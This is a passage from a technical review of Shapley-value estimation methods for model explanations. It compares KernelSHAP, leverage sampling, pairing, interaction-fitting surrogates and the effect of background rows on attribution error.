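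To test their formula, Mayer and Wüthrich used a game with four features and v(S) = exp(Σ over i in S of βᵢ) − 1, where β = (−0.5, 0.1, 0.8, −0.2). The exact Shapley values are about −0.603, 0.119, 0.945 and −0.240. They drew 1,000 samples at each of five sizes (256, 1,024, 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 coalitions) and kept only samples that determined the attributions. The average bias was negligible, and the spread of the estimates matched the formula at every size.

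This is an easy test, because a game with four features has only 14 intermediate coalitions and a sample of 256 contains each of them about 18 times on average. In practice, the analyst samples only a tiny fraction of the coalitions. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for sample sizes at which the leading term approximates the actual error well. For values of v within a fixed range, they proved that a sample of order d log⁴ d is enough for KernelSHAP. With 100 features and a constant of 1, that would be about 45,000 coalitions. Much smaller samples may also be enough, because the proof shows only that this size is sufficient.

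The analyst also has to estimate I and J from her own sample, and these estimates can be misleading when the sample is small. If she samples only {1} and {1, 2} from the small game, the regression fits both values exactly, so the estimated error is zero, even though the attributions of features 2 and 3 are each wrong by 0.5.

### Sampling by leverage

The kernel weights define the regression whose solution is the Shapley values, but an analyst can sample coalitions with any positive probabilities q(S) if she weights each draw by k(|S|)/q(S) in the fit. Musco and Witter (2025), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call KernelSHAP's choice of probabilities a heuristic and replace it with one from regression theory.

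LeverageSHAP uses leverage scores to decide which rows to sample. In a regression with data matrix X, the leverage score of row a is a(XᵀX)⁺aᵀ, where ⁺ denotes a generalised inverse. It measures how strongly the fitted value at that row responds to the row's own observed value. A row has high leverage if few other rows carry the same information, so a sample that omits it may lose that information altogether. Drawing rows in proportion to their leverage scores makes it less likely that the sample lacks information needed for a stable fit, and the analyst can do this before evaluating v on any coalition.

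Computing leverage scores for a matrix with 2^d − 2 rows would normally be as infeasible as evaluating every coalition, but Musco and Witter found a simple formula. Once the constraint is built into the regression, XᵀX becomes a multiple of the identity matrix on the vectors that sum to zero, and the leverage score of a coalition of size s is 1/C(d, s). The scores for each size add up to 1, so the analyst can sample by leverage by picking a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. The last column of the table gives the resulting shares, with 22% for sizes 1 and 9 together.

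The resulting guarantee holds for a finite sample. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a budget of order

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

is enough for the weighted sum of squared misses to be at most 1 + ε times its minimum, with probability at least 1 − δ. Because XᵀX is so simple, this also limits the error in the attributions themselves:

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε × γ × ‖φ‖²

The factor γ measures the error of the best additive fit relative to the size of the fit, after removing the equal share that every feature receives. It is 0 for a model without interactions and 3 in the small game. An analyst with a black-box model cannot use the guarantee to calculate how many coalitions she needs, because she does not know γ and the guarantee omits the constant in front of the budget. She can still conclude from it that the budget has to grow only slightly faster than the number of features, as long as ε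 and δ stay fixed. Reducing δ, the chance of failure, from 10% to 1% greatly increases the required budget, because it makes the second term ten times as large.

When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, no such finite-sample guarantee existed for KernelSHAP. They note in a later version that Chen et al. (2025) have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too. The case for LeverageSHAP now depends more on its accuracy.

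The large-sample formula shows when to expect an improvement. If the analyst draws coalitions independently by leverage, the summed squared error is about

[ d(d − 1)/m ] × Σ over s = 1, …, d − 1 of R_s / ( s(d − s) )

When the average squared miss is the same at every size, this equals KernelSHAP's error. Leverage sampling does better when the misses are larger at middle sizes, which is the usual pattern because the constraint pins the fit to v at both ends. Take a model whose only interaction is a single product of two features, worth 1 when both are present:

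| Summed squared error × m | d = 3 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.00 | 5.19 | 87.2 |
| Leverage sampling | 1.00 | 4.50 | 49.5 |
| Permutation sampling | 1.00 | 4.50 | 49.5 |

Because KernelSHAP samples extreme coalition sizes more often, it does 15% worse in this model with ten features and 76% worse with 100. The table also shows no gain from using every coalition value for every feature, since each value carries noise from the product into the attributions of all 100 features. This counts against a common argument for regression, made by Olsen and Jullum (2025) in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, who consider KernelSHAP more efficient than permutation sampling because it reuses values in this way. Neither sampling rule is optimal in general. Liu and colleagues propose using a pilot sample to learn where the misses are large and then sampling more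 heavily there.

Musco and Witter tested their method on eight data sets with 4 to 101 features. They trained boosted trees, for which the exact Shapley values are available, and compared LeverageSHAP with a plain KernelSHAP and with the optimised version in the widely used SHAP library. The table gives the mean of ‖φ̂ − φ‖²/‖φ‖² over 100 runs for four of the data sets, with a budget of ten coalitions per feature:

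| Data set | Features | Plain KernelSHAP | SHAP library | LeverageSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.0266 | 0.0034 | 0.0003 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.0673 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0604 | 0.0076 | 0.0053 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.1200 | 0.0233 | 0.0156 |

LeverageSHAP had the lowest mean error on every data set except the smallest, where it tied with the library because the budget covered all 16 coalitions. On average, its error was about half the library's. On the Communities data, an error of 0.0156 means the error vector is about an eighth as long as the attribution vector, which is still noticeable. Most of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP comes from evaluating each coalition together with its complement and avoiding repeats, both of which the library also does. Errors rose with γ for all the regression methods, so γ reflects a real difficulty and is not just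 a by-product of the proof.

### Avoiding repeats and correcting the weights

Drawing with replacement wastes part of the sample when the number of features is modest. With ten features and 100 draws, about 39 draws fall on the 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9, but only about 17 of those coalitions are drawn at all. The repeats require no extra queries, but they add noise. If one coalition is drawn four times and another of the same size once, the regression weights them 4 to 1, even though coalitions of the same size should have equal weight.

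The SHAP library deals with this by including every coalition of certain sizes. It starts with sizes 1 and d − 1, and includes all their coalitions if the budget is large enough that each would be expected to be drawn at least once. It then applies the same test to sizes 2 and d − 2 with the remaining budget, and continues inwards. Olsen and Jullum show that with ten features, sizes 1 and 9 are fully included once the budget reaches 52, and sizes 2 and 8 once it reaches 268. The library draws the other coalitions at random and scales their weights to add up to the share of the kernel weight that belongs to the remaining sizes.

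LeverageSHAP instead includes each pair of complementary coalitions independently, with a probability proportional to their leverage scores and capped at 1. It sets the constant of proportionality so that the expected number of evaluations matches the budget. With ten features and a budget of 100, including v(∅) and v(N), it takes all 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9 and about 11 of each other size. No coalition can be included twice, and each included coalition is weighted by its kernel weight divided by its probability of inclusion.

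Olsen and Jullum correct the weights for coalitions drawn with replacement. Suppose a coalition has probability p in each of L draws. Instead of weighting it by the number of times it happened to come up, they use the expected number, given that it came up at least once. This is proportional to

p / [ 1 − (1 − p)^L ]

The plain kernel weight p would be wrong here because a rare coalition in the sample must also represent similar ones that the sample missed. With ten features and 100 draws, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the kernel weight of a coalition of five. After the correction, its weight is only about 2.2 times as large.

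Olsen and Jullum's recommended version applies this correction, includes all coalitions of some sizes as the library does, and always uses complements, which version 0.46.0 of the library left out for coalitions containing exactly half the features. They tested it on a boosted-tree model with ten simulated features, a linear model with 20, and a random forest that predicts the quality of red wine from 11 measurements. To reach the same mean absolute error, it needed 5–50% fewer coalitions than the SHAP library, 25–50% fewer than KernelSHAP with complements, and 50–95% fewer than plain KernelSHAP. In the simulation with ten features and correlations of 0.2, it was as accurate with 250 coalitions as the library was with 500.

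All their tests used the conditional value function, but the method also applies to the marginal one, since it changes only how coalitions are chosen and weighted. The number of features is a more serious limit on the result. With 20 features or fewer, a realistic budget covers a good part of all coalitions, and repeats are common. With 100 features, almost every coalition outside the extreme sizes is sampled at most once, so the counts and the corrected weights are nearly the same and the correction probably gains much less.

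### Updating the fit in small batches

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-Shapley*, replace the single large regression with a series of small ones. In each round, their algorithm draws a fresh batch of coalitions and computes

new estimate = t × old estimate + (1 − t) × δ

where t is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It chooses δ so that the new estimate fits the batch well, with a penalty of λ‖δ‖² for large values. The penalty guarantees a unique solution even if the batch contains many repeats. The algorithm stops when the estimated standard errors are small compared with the gap between the largest and smallest attribution. A second version, Stable-SIM-Shapley, also rejects batches that would increase the variance too much and corrects for the starting value of zero.

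Fan and colleagues state that each attribution's variance is at most (1 − t)² times that of KernelSHAP on one batch, but this cannot be true for every penalty. Without a penalty, the least-squares fit alone determines the new estimate, and δ cancels the previous estimate. Each round therefore returns KernelSHAP's answer for the latest batch, with the same variance, whatever the value of t. A very small penalty changes this only slightly. A larger one makes the estimate retain more from earlier rounds, but it also pulls the attributions towards an equal split of the total, a bias that more rounds will not remove.

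On four data sets, Fan and colleagues explained individual predictions with SIM-Shapley in 0.5 to 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 to 12.6 seconds for KernelSHAP under the same stopping threshold. The time saved ranged from about a third on bike-rental data to about 85% on credit data, where the stable version was the faster of the two. They judged quality by the correlation with KernelSHAP's attributions, which ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 for individual predictions, and did not measure the error against exact Shapley values. An estimate can shrink every attribution by the same proportion and still correlate highly with KernelSHAP's. Two highly correlated estimates can also disagree over which features matter most. For one prediction of death in hospital for an emergency patient, only six of KernelSHAP's top ten features were also in SIM-Shapley's top ten.

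## How pairing samples and fitting interactions reduce the error

In paired sampling, KernelSHAP evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement (all the other features), and permutation sampling follows each ordering with its reverse. If a model's features interact at most two at a time, pairing removes the sampling error completely. Interactions among three or more features still cause errors, and several newer estimators reduce these errors by fitting the interactions directly.

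### An ordering and its reverse

In the small game f = x1 + x2·x3, the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives the attributions (1, 0, 1) and the reverse ordering gives (1, 1, 0). Averaging the two gives the exact Shapley values, (1, 0.5, 0.5), with six evaluations of f.

The same thing happens in any game that consists of single-feature effects aᵢ and pairwise interactions aᵢⱼ. When feature i arrives, it collects aᵢ and its interactions with the features already present. In the reverse ordering it collects aᵢ and its interactions with all the others. The average over the two orderings is

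aᵢ + ½ × Σ over j ≠ i of aᵢⱼ

This is the Shapley value, which splits each interaction equally. Any ordering will do, and one pair is enough.

Pairing does not remove the noise from drawing background rows. In the variant where an absent x3 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, one pair gives feature 2 an attribution of either 0.5 or 1, depending on the row drawn, while the exact attribution is 0.75.

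It also fails to remove all the error when three features interact. For f = x1·x2·x3 with a baseline of zeros, whichever feature comes last gets the full credit of 1. The ordering 1, 2, 3 and its reverse therefore average to (1/2, 0, 1/2), although each feature should get 1/3. The middle feature always gets nothing, so the analyst has to average over several pairs. Pairing still helps here. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) gives the general rule. If σ² is the variance of a feature's change in one ordering and γ is its covariance with the change in the reverse ordering, the average over K pairs has variance

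(σ² + γ) / (2K)

Without pairing, the estimate from 2K independent orderings has variance σ²/(2K). For the product of three features, σ² is 2/9 and γ is −1/9, so pairing halves the variance.

If γ is positive, pairing increases the variance. Suppose a model returns 1 when at least two of three risk factors are present, and 0 otherwise. The middle feature in any ordering gets all the credit, and it stays in the middle when the ordering is reversed. The reversed ordering therefore gives the same attributions as the original, so the variance is twice that of two independent orderings.

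### What one pair gets exactly right

The SHAP library's manual stated without proof that paired permutation sampling is exact up to interaction order 2. Mayer and Wüthrich proved this. They also proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact up to order 2 as soon as the sample determines the attributions, which takes d − 1 suitable coalitions and their complements. In the small game, the regression gave (1, 0, 1) with {1} and {1, 2} alone. Adding their complements, {2, 3} and {3}, makes the result exact.

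These are also the four intermediate coalitions that the ordering 1, 2, 3 and its reverse pass through. If KernelSHAP uses only the coalitions from one ordering and its reverse, it always gives the same attributions as averaging the two passes. The methods differ once they combine several samples.

The difference matters when a model is a sum of parts that share no features. Permutation sampling gives each part its correct total, so with pairing, any part without interactions above order 2 comes out exactly right. KernelSHAP does not have this property. Mayer and Wüthrich show the contrast in a game where features 1 and 2 form one part and features 3, 4 and 5 form another, which includes a three-way interaction:

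| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.1116 | 0.5998 | 0.7837 |
| One ordering and its reverse | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.5522 | 1.4810 | 0.3431 |

The estimates for features 3, 4 and 5 are far off, but their sum of 0.2719 is correct. Paired KernelSHAP, with 100 sampled coalitions and their complements, gave feature 1 an attribution of −0.8593. A five-feature game has only 15 complementary pairs, so the sample probably included nearly all of them. The error comes mainly from drawing some pairs more often than others, which lets errors in fitting the second part affect the first part.

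An analyst can also use the covariances between features' recorded changes to help find such parts, because features in different parts have zero covariance. In a real sample the covariance will only be close to zero, so she has to choose a cut-off.

### Why pairing works

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* gives a reason that applies to interactions of any order. Let Sᶜ be the complement of S, and split the value function into an odd and an even part:

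v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ] / 2

v_even(S) = [ v(S) + v(Sᶜ) ] / 2

Swapping the present and absent features reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. To see why, take a coalition S of size s that contains feature i. In the Shapley formula, S and its complement have the same coefficient with opposite signs, so the formula becomes

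φᵢ = Σ over all S containing i of [ (s − 1)!(d − s)! / d! ] × [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ]

If every coalition has the same value as its complement, all the attributions are 0.

In the small game, with xᵢ equal to 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise, the odd part is x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/2 − 1, which is additive and has the Shapley values as its coefficients. The interaction between features 2 and 3 is entirely in the even part, as it is for any product of two features. But the odd part of a product of three features still contains a three-way interaction.

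A single coalition value mixes the two parts, and evaluating the complement separates them. Suppose the regression fits a function g. Its squared misses on S and Sᶜ add up to

2 × [ v_odd(S) − g_odd(S) ]² + 2 × [ v_even(S) − g_even(S) ]²

The best choice of g_odd therefore does not depend on v_even, and only g_odd affects the attributions.

Li and colleagues prove that pairing has a similar effect on estimators that average coalition values, such as unbiased KernelSHAP. When paired, such an estimator works with v_odd instead of v. In the small game, this reduces the product of the summed squared error and the number of evaluations from 3.83 to 1.67. Adding 10 to every coalition's value raises the unpaired figure to 683.83 but leaves the paired figure at 1.67, because a constant belongs to the even part.

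With pairing, m evaluations give only m/2 independent samples. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's large-sample variance, but they compare n pairs with n single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many evaluations. With equal numbers of evaluations, pairing reduces the summed error only if the even part of the misses is larger than the odd part. This is usually true when pairwise interactions dominate. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* reports that, with 10,000 evaluations, paired sampling was more accurate than unpaired sampling for every model it tested.

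Mayer and Wüthrich also suggest testing for higher-order interactions by checking whether paired KernelSHAP gives the same answer for every set of coalitions that determines the attributions. Agreement shows only that the odd part of v is additive, not, as they conclude, that v has no interactions above order 2. For example, suppose v is 1 when an even number of four features are present and 0 otherwise. Every coalition has the same value as its complement, so every such set gives zero for all four attributions, yet v contains a four-way interaction.

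### Adding interactions to the regression

To reduce the remaining error, the analyst can include interactions in the function that she fits to v. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add products of features to KernelSHAP's regression. The coefficient c_T of an interaction T counts only towards coalitions that contain every feature in T. After the fit, each interaction is shared equally among its members:

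φᵢ = cᵢ + Σ over all fitted interactions T containing i of c_T/|T|

Taking the Shapley values of the fit with interactions gives the exact Shapley values of v once the sample covers every coalition, whichever interactions the analyst includes. This is because v and its best fit with interactions have the same best additive fit. By the regression theorem behind KernelSHAP, the coefficients of that additive fit are the Shapley values of both.

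Fumagalli and colleagues prove that fitting pairwise interactions to a paired sample gives the same Shapley value estimates as paired KernelSHAP, as long as the sample is large enough to determine all the coefficients. Paired KernelSHAP therefore has the benefit of the pairwise terms without fitting them. Fumagalli and colleagues also found in experiments that orders 3 and 4 give the same estimates as each other, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* has since proved this for every odd order and the even order that follows it.

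PolySHAP therefore becomes useful at order 3, but the number of terms is then a problem. A model with 30 features has 4,060 possible three-way interactions, and one with 100 features has 161,700. The sample must contain more coalitions than there are terms, and the regression time grows with the square of the number of terms. Fumagalli and colleagues found that including all interactions up to order 3 gave the lowest error on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, they could include only a small fraction of the three-way interactions, and the gains were modest.

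### Boosted trees as a surrogate

RegressionMSR, the method of Witter and colleagues, replaces the polynomial with boosted trees:

1. Evaluate v on a sample of coalitions and represent each one as a row of zeros and ones.
2. Train boosted trees h to predict v(S) from these rows.
3. Compute the exact Shapley values of h with an algorithm for trees.
4. Estimate the Shapley values of the remainder v − h by maximum sample reuse, and add them to those of h.

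By linearity, the Shapley values of h and v − h add up to those of v. The variance of step 4 depends on [v(S) − h(S)]² instead of v(S)², so it is small if the trees fit v well.

Without the correction in step 4, the estimate could stay wrong at any budget. Suppose an analyst fits an additive surrogate to x1·x2·x3 by ordinary regression, with equal weight on all eight coalitions. Each feature gets 1/4 instead of 1/3, and more data cannot fix the error because she has already used every coalition. KernelSHAP avoids this error through its special weights and its constraint on the sum, but boosted trees are usually trained without either. A limit on tree depth or a penalty on complexity can also keep h different from v, even when the training data cover all coalitions. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, tested the correction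 on 32 tables and found that it improves estimates of Shapley values. They advise more caution when estimating interactions, because the correction then adds much more noise.

The correction works less well if it uses the coalitions the trees were trained on. Trees fit their training data too closely, which makes the remainder look smaller than it is and biases the estimate towards the Shapley values of h. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the sample into ten parts, train on nine, correct on the tenth, and average the results over the ten choices of held-out part. This makes the estimate unbiased. Using all the data for both steps is 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast, but typically gives an error 1.8 times as large.

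### Fitting only the odd part

OddSHAP, from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, uses trees to choose the interactions and a regression to estimate them. The products in PolySHAP do not suit this purpose because they are neither odd nor even. OddSHAP instead uses Fourier terms. The term for a set T is

χ_T(S) = (−1)^|S ∩ T|

It is 1 if S contains an even number of the features in T, and −1 otherwise. The term is odd if T has an odd number of members and even if T has an even number, so the algorithm can leave out every even interaction:

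1. Sample complementary pairs of coalitions, with all sizes equally likely, and compute v_odd for each pair.
2. Fit boosted trees to the coalition values, convert them into Fourier terms, and keep the largest terms of odd order.
3. Fit the single-feature terms and the selected interactions to v_odd, using KernelSHAP's weights and requiring the attributions to add up to v(N) − v(∅).
4. Compute the Shapley values of the fitted function, in which a term with coefficient β_T contributes −2β_T/|T| to each member of T.

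The standard setting allows one term for every ten evaluations. With 100 features and a budget of 10,000 evaluations, this leaves 900 terms for interactions. If the budget is below ten evaluations per feature, the algorithm skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

OddSHAP needs no separate correction when it uses the regression. If the trees select the wrong interactions, the estimate is less accurate, but it still reaches the exact Shapley values when the sample covers every coalition. The main drawback is computing time, which grows with the cube of the budget because a larger budget also adds terms. For budgets above 10,000, the regression takes almost all of the algorithm's own running time.

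All these methods choose their coalitions without looking at earlier results. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses them one at a time, for cases where a single evaluation takes a lot of computation, such as when it requires retraining a model. It uses a Gaussian process to predict the value of every coalition and the uncertainty of each prediction. The Gaussian process treats two coalitions as similar if they differ in few features, and learns how much each feature matters for this comparison. Each step evaluates the coalition expected to reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values the most. In games with 8 to 101 players, this was more accurate than existing methods when only a few evaluations were allowed. An ordinary predictor runs so quickly that choosing each coalition this carefully would rarely be worthwhile.

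### How much the error falls

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* compares the estimators on 30 predictions from each of eight models. For tabular data, the models are boosted trees, v is the marginal value function with 50 background rows, and TreeSHAP computes the exact Shapley values. The budget is roughly 100 coalitions per feature. The table gives the mean squared error for the four real tabular data sets: house prices, tumour measurements, a health survey, and crime rates in US communities.

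| Estimator | Estate (15 features) | Cancer (30) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 5.3 × 10^-3 | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 3.5 × 10^-3 | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.4 × 10^-4 | 3.2 × 10^-5 | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 0.75 |
| PolySHAP, order 3 | 3.2 × 10^-7 | 4.0 × 10^-5 | – | – |
| Boosted trees, uncorrected | 3.3 × 10^-5 | 4.2 × 10^-4 | 7.0 × 10^-4 | 5.3 |
| RegressionMSR | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 3.0 × 10^-4 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 0.56 |
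| OddSHAP | 5.1 × 10^-7 | 4.2 × 10^-6 | 5.8 × 10^-5 | 0.13 |

The errors are in squared units of each model's output, so they are comparable only within a column. On the Cancer data, OddSHAP's typical error per feature is about 0.002, compared with 0.006 for LeverageSHAP and 0.010 for permutation sampling. Permutation sampling would need about 26 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP, because its squared error is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations. PolySHAP is slightly worse than LeverageSHAP on these data, probably because 2,281 evaluations are too few to fit the 4,525 terms up to order 3.

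The correction in RegressionMSR reduces the error of the boosted trees on all four data sets, by a factor of more than nine on Crime. But on Cancer, the trees are less accurate than permutation sampling with or without the correction. A flexible surrogate can therefore do worse than a simple method if it fits v poorly at the available budget.

Fitting more interactions does not always make OddSHAP more accurate. With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 terms, its error was at least six times lower than LeverageSHAP's for every model, and 62 times lower on Cancer. Allowing one term for every two evaluations caused overfitting and reduced these gains.

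### When the explained model is also made of trees

The tabular part of this benchmark favours tree surrogates. With a single background row, each leaf of the explained model contributes to v(S) only if S contains certain features and lacks certain others. A leaf in a tree trained on coalitions applies the same kind of condition, so boosted trees can in principle reproduce v exactly. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that this gives RegressionMSR an advantage in their tests. OddSHAP probably benefits too, since it uses boosted trees to select its interactions.

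The advantage of tree surrogates extends beyond tree models. Witter and colleagues explained neural networks on their four tables with fewer than 30 features. With 40 evaluations per feature, RegressionMSR had a lower mean error than LeverageSHAP on three of them, by factors of about 3, 3 and 31. On the fourth, its error was about 50% higher, though both errors were tiny. The only neural networks in the OddSHAP benchmark classify text and images. OddSHAP's error on them was 1.7 and 2.7 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, a smaller gain than on any of the four tables.

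Fractional factorial designs depend even more on the assumption that interactions are simple. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes these designs as experiments that save runs by giving up estimates of some higher-order interactions. Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to Shapley values in 2025. Their method evaluates a fixed set of coalitions, whose number grows with the square of d, and assumes that v has no interactions of order 5 or higher. Interactions of orders 2 and 4 do not affect the Shapley values because they cancel in the formula.

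On the Cancer data, this design had a mean squared error of 6.4 × 10^-7, less than a sixth of OddSHAP's. Its error was about 35 times OddSHAP's for the text network and 40 times for the image network, and larger than that of permutation sampling for both. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* shows that interactions above order 5 were negligible in the tree models but substantial in the neural networks, which explains the difference. Zhou and colleagues' bias correction made the results worse for almost every model. An analyst with a black-box model usually cannot tell in advance whether high-order interactions are negligible, and if they are not, drawing more coalitions from the same design will not fix the estimate.

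### Permutation sampling or regression at equal cost

Comparing permutation sampling with KernelSHAP by number of samples favours permutation sampling, because an ordering and its reverse take about 2d evaluations for d features, while a coalition and its complement take two. In a game with ten features, Mayer and Wüthrich found that paired permutation sampling had much smaller standard errors than paired KernelSHAP for the same number of samples. After they adjusted for the number of evaluations, paired KernelSHAP was better.

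A model whose only interaction is a product of three features, worth 1 when all three are present, shows how pairing changes the comparison. The large-sample formulas give these errors:

| Summed squared error × m | d = 3 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 1.33 | 6.0 | 66 |
| Permutation sampling, paired | 0.67 | 3.0 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.67 | 8.6 | 145 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.33 | 1.7 | 29 |
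| Leverage sampling | 1.67 | 7.5 | 82.5 |
| Leverage sampling, paired | 0.33 | 1.5 | 16.5 |

Without pairing, permutation sampling has the lowest error. Pairing halves that error, but it cuts the error of both regression methods by a factor of five, making them more accurate than permutation sampling.

The methods also distribute the error differently across features. With 100 features and 10,000 evaluations, paired permutation sampling has a standard error of about 0.033 for each of the three interacting features, whose exact attributions from the product are 1/3. Regression with paired leverage sampling has a standard error of about 0.007 for the same features. The other 97 features have no error under permutation sampling and a standard error of about 0.004 under leverage sampling. Regression is therefore much better at measuring the features that interact, but permutation sampling is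 better at showing that a feature has no effect.

In tests on real data, regression is usually more accurate than the permutation method. Witter and colleagues compared the SHAP library's permutation method with two regression methods, KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP, on eight data sets, at 40 evaluations per feature. The permutation method and KernelSHAP both used pairing. LeverageSHAP had a lower mean error than the permutation method on all eight data sets, and KernelSHAP did on six. The clearest exception was a breast cancer data set with 30 features, where the permutation method's error was less than half of KernelSHAP's and only 10% above LeverageSHAP's.

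## How the choice and number of background rows change the result

Under the marginal value function, each v(S) is an average over background rows. If an analyst draws 100 background rows at random from a large training set, evaluating all 2^d coalitions gives her the exact attributions for those 100 rows, but these still have sampling error as estimates of the attributions for the whole training set.

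### The error that more coalitions leave in place

Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, analyse this error for independently drawn rows when every coalition is evaluated. They prove that the attributions are unbiased and that their expected squared error is at most a constant divided by the number of rows. With n background rows and m sampled coalitions, the total is therefore roughly

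expected squared error ≈ A/n + B/m

where A depends on how much the attributions vary from one background row to another, and B depends on the model's interactions and the estimator. Raising m shrinks only the B/m term.

The A/n term sets a floor on the error of methods that fix the background in advance, as KernelSHAP normally does. Permutation sampling has no such floor if it draws a new row from the whole training set for each ordering, because the number of rows drawn then grows with the number of orderings.

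In a linear model, all the error comes from the choice of rows. With a sampled background, the attribution is

φ̂ᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where x̄ᵢ is the feature's mean in the sampled rows. If the feature has standard deviation σᵢ in the population, the standard error of the attribution is |βᵢ|σᵢ/√n. With 100 rows this is 0.1·|βᵢ|σᵢ, even when the analyst evaluates every coalition.

An error of this size can reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose a linear credit score depends on income and savings, which are independent, and one standard deviation of either changes the score by 10 points. For one applicant, the exact attributions are 6 points for income and 5 for savings. With 100 background rows, each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, and the gap between them has a standard error of 1.4 points. Savings then gets the larger estimate in about 24% of samples.

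| Background rows | Standard error of each attribution | Chance that savings ranks above income | Chance that two analysts get different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 points | 41% | 48% |
| 100 | 1.0 point | 24% | 36% |
| 400 | 0.5 points | 8% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 1% | 3% |

The last column assumes that each analyst draws her own rows. If people with high incomes also tend to have high savings, the errors in the two attributions partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance of putting the two attributions in the wrong order at 100 rows falls from 24% to 6%.

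### Estimating the error from the rows themselves

The analyst can estimate this error without drawing a second background. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use the linearity of the Shapley value to write the attribution as an average of comparisons with single rows:

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σₖ φᵢ(bₖ)

Here φᵢ(bₖ) is the attribution when row bₖ is the entire background. If these n numbers have standard deviation s, the standard error of their average is s/√n, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Calculating the standard error takes no extra model queries, because computing v(S) already requires the output for each row, but the software has to keep those outputs separate. To check whether one feature really ranks above another, the analyst can apply the same formula to the difference between their single-row attributions. For income and savings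 above, she would need about 770 rows for a gap of 1 point to equal 1.96 standard errors.

Merrick and Taly tried this on a boosted-tree model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from five features. For a prediction of 210 rentals, 100 random rows gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10 and the working-day indicator 8. The intervals were wide:

| Feature | 95% interval, 100 rows | 95% interval, full test set |
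|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −36 to 15 | 0.0 to 5.1 |
| Working day | −1 to 12 | 0.6 to 2.0 |

The estimate of −10 for the hour probably had the wrong sign. Its interval implies that the single-row attributions had a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, while their average over the full test set was about 3. This average was small because positive and negative values nearly cancelled, even though the hour received the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the single-row comparisons.

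When the coalitions are also sampled, the interval has to cover the error from sampling them as well as the error from sampling background rows. Merrick and Taly draw independent random orderings for each background row and compute an unbiased estimate for each row, so the spread of the estimates reflects the choice of both rows and orderings.

### Early evidence and software defaults

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (*An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, 2022) measured how attributions become more stable as the background grows. They trained a neural network on 31,442 intensive-care admissions to predict death in hospital. For each of several background sizes between 100 and 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds from the training admissions and used each one to explain the predictions for the same 13,476 other admissions. They computed the attributions with DeepExplainer,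 a method from the SHAP library that needs access to the network's internals.

Increasing the number of background rows from 100 to 1,000 cut the variance of the attributions for age, summed over admissions, from 153 to 11. Across all the variables, the variance fell by factors of 5 to 23, with a median of about 13, compared with the factor of 10 expected from the 1/n rule.

Rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by the sum of their absolute attributions over all admissions, then scored how many neighbouring pairs in one ranking also appeared in another. The average score, where 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.43 at 100 background rows to 0.64 at 1,000. A looser score, based only on whether the same variables fall in each quarter of the ranking, rose from 0.87 to 0.92. The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle two. These results come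 from one model on one data set, and the rankings combine all predictions, so the scores do not measure how stable the ranking for a single patient would be.

Despite such results, software tends to encourage small backgrounds, because running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. According to its documentation, the SHAP library's standard tool for filling in absent values uses at most 100 rows by default and draws a subsample from any larger table. The same documentation calls 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 rows "reasonable choices". For KernelSHAP, the SHAP documentation suggests the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference row or a k-means summary for larger ones. *Shapley Additive Explanations*, a guide to the InterpretML explanation library, shows a KernelSHAP warning about slow runs for a training set of only 455 rows.

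If the analyst supplies no background, the R package kernelshap, from the open-source developers ModelOriented, draws 200 random rows from the table of rows she wants to explain. If that table has fewer than 50 rows, she must supply a background herself. The default can change the meaning of the result without warning. For example, if she explains only rejected applicants, the package compares each of them with other rejected applicants. ModelOriented advises passing up to 500 rows of the training data instead.

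### When a new background is a new question

An analyst may also change the background on purpose to get a different comparison. This changes the exact Shapley values, so the difference is not an error.

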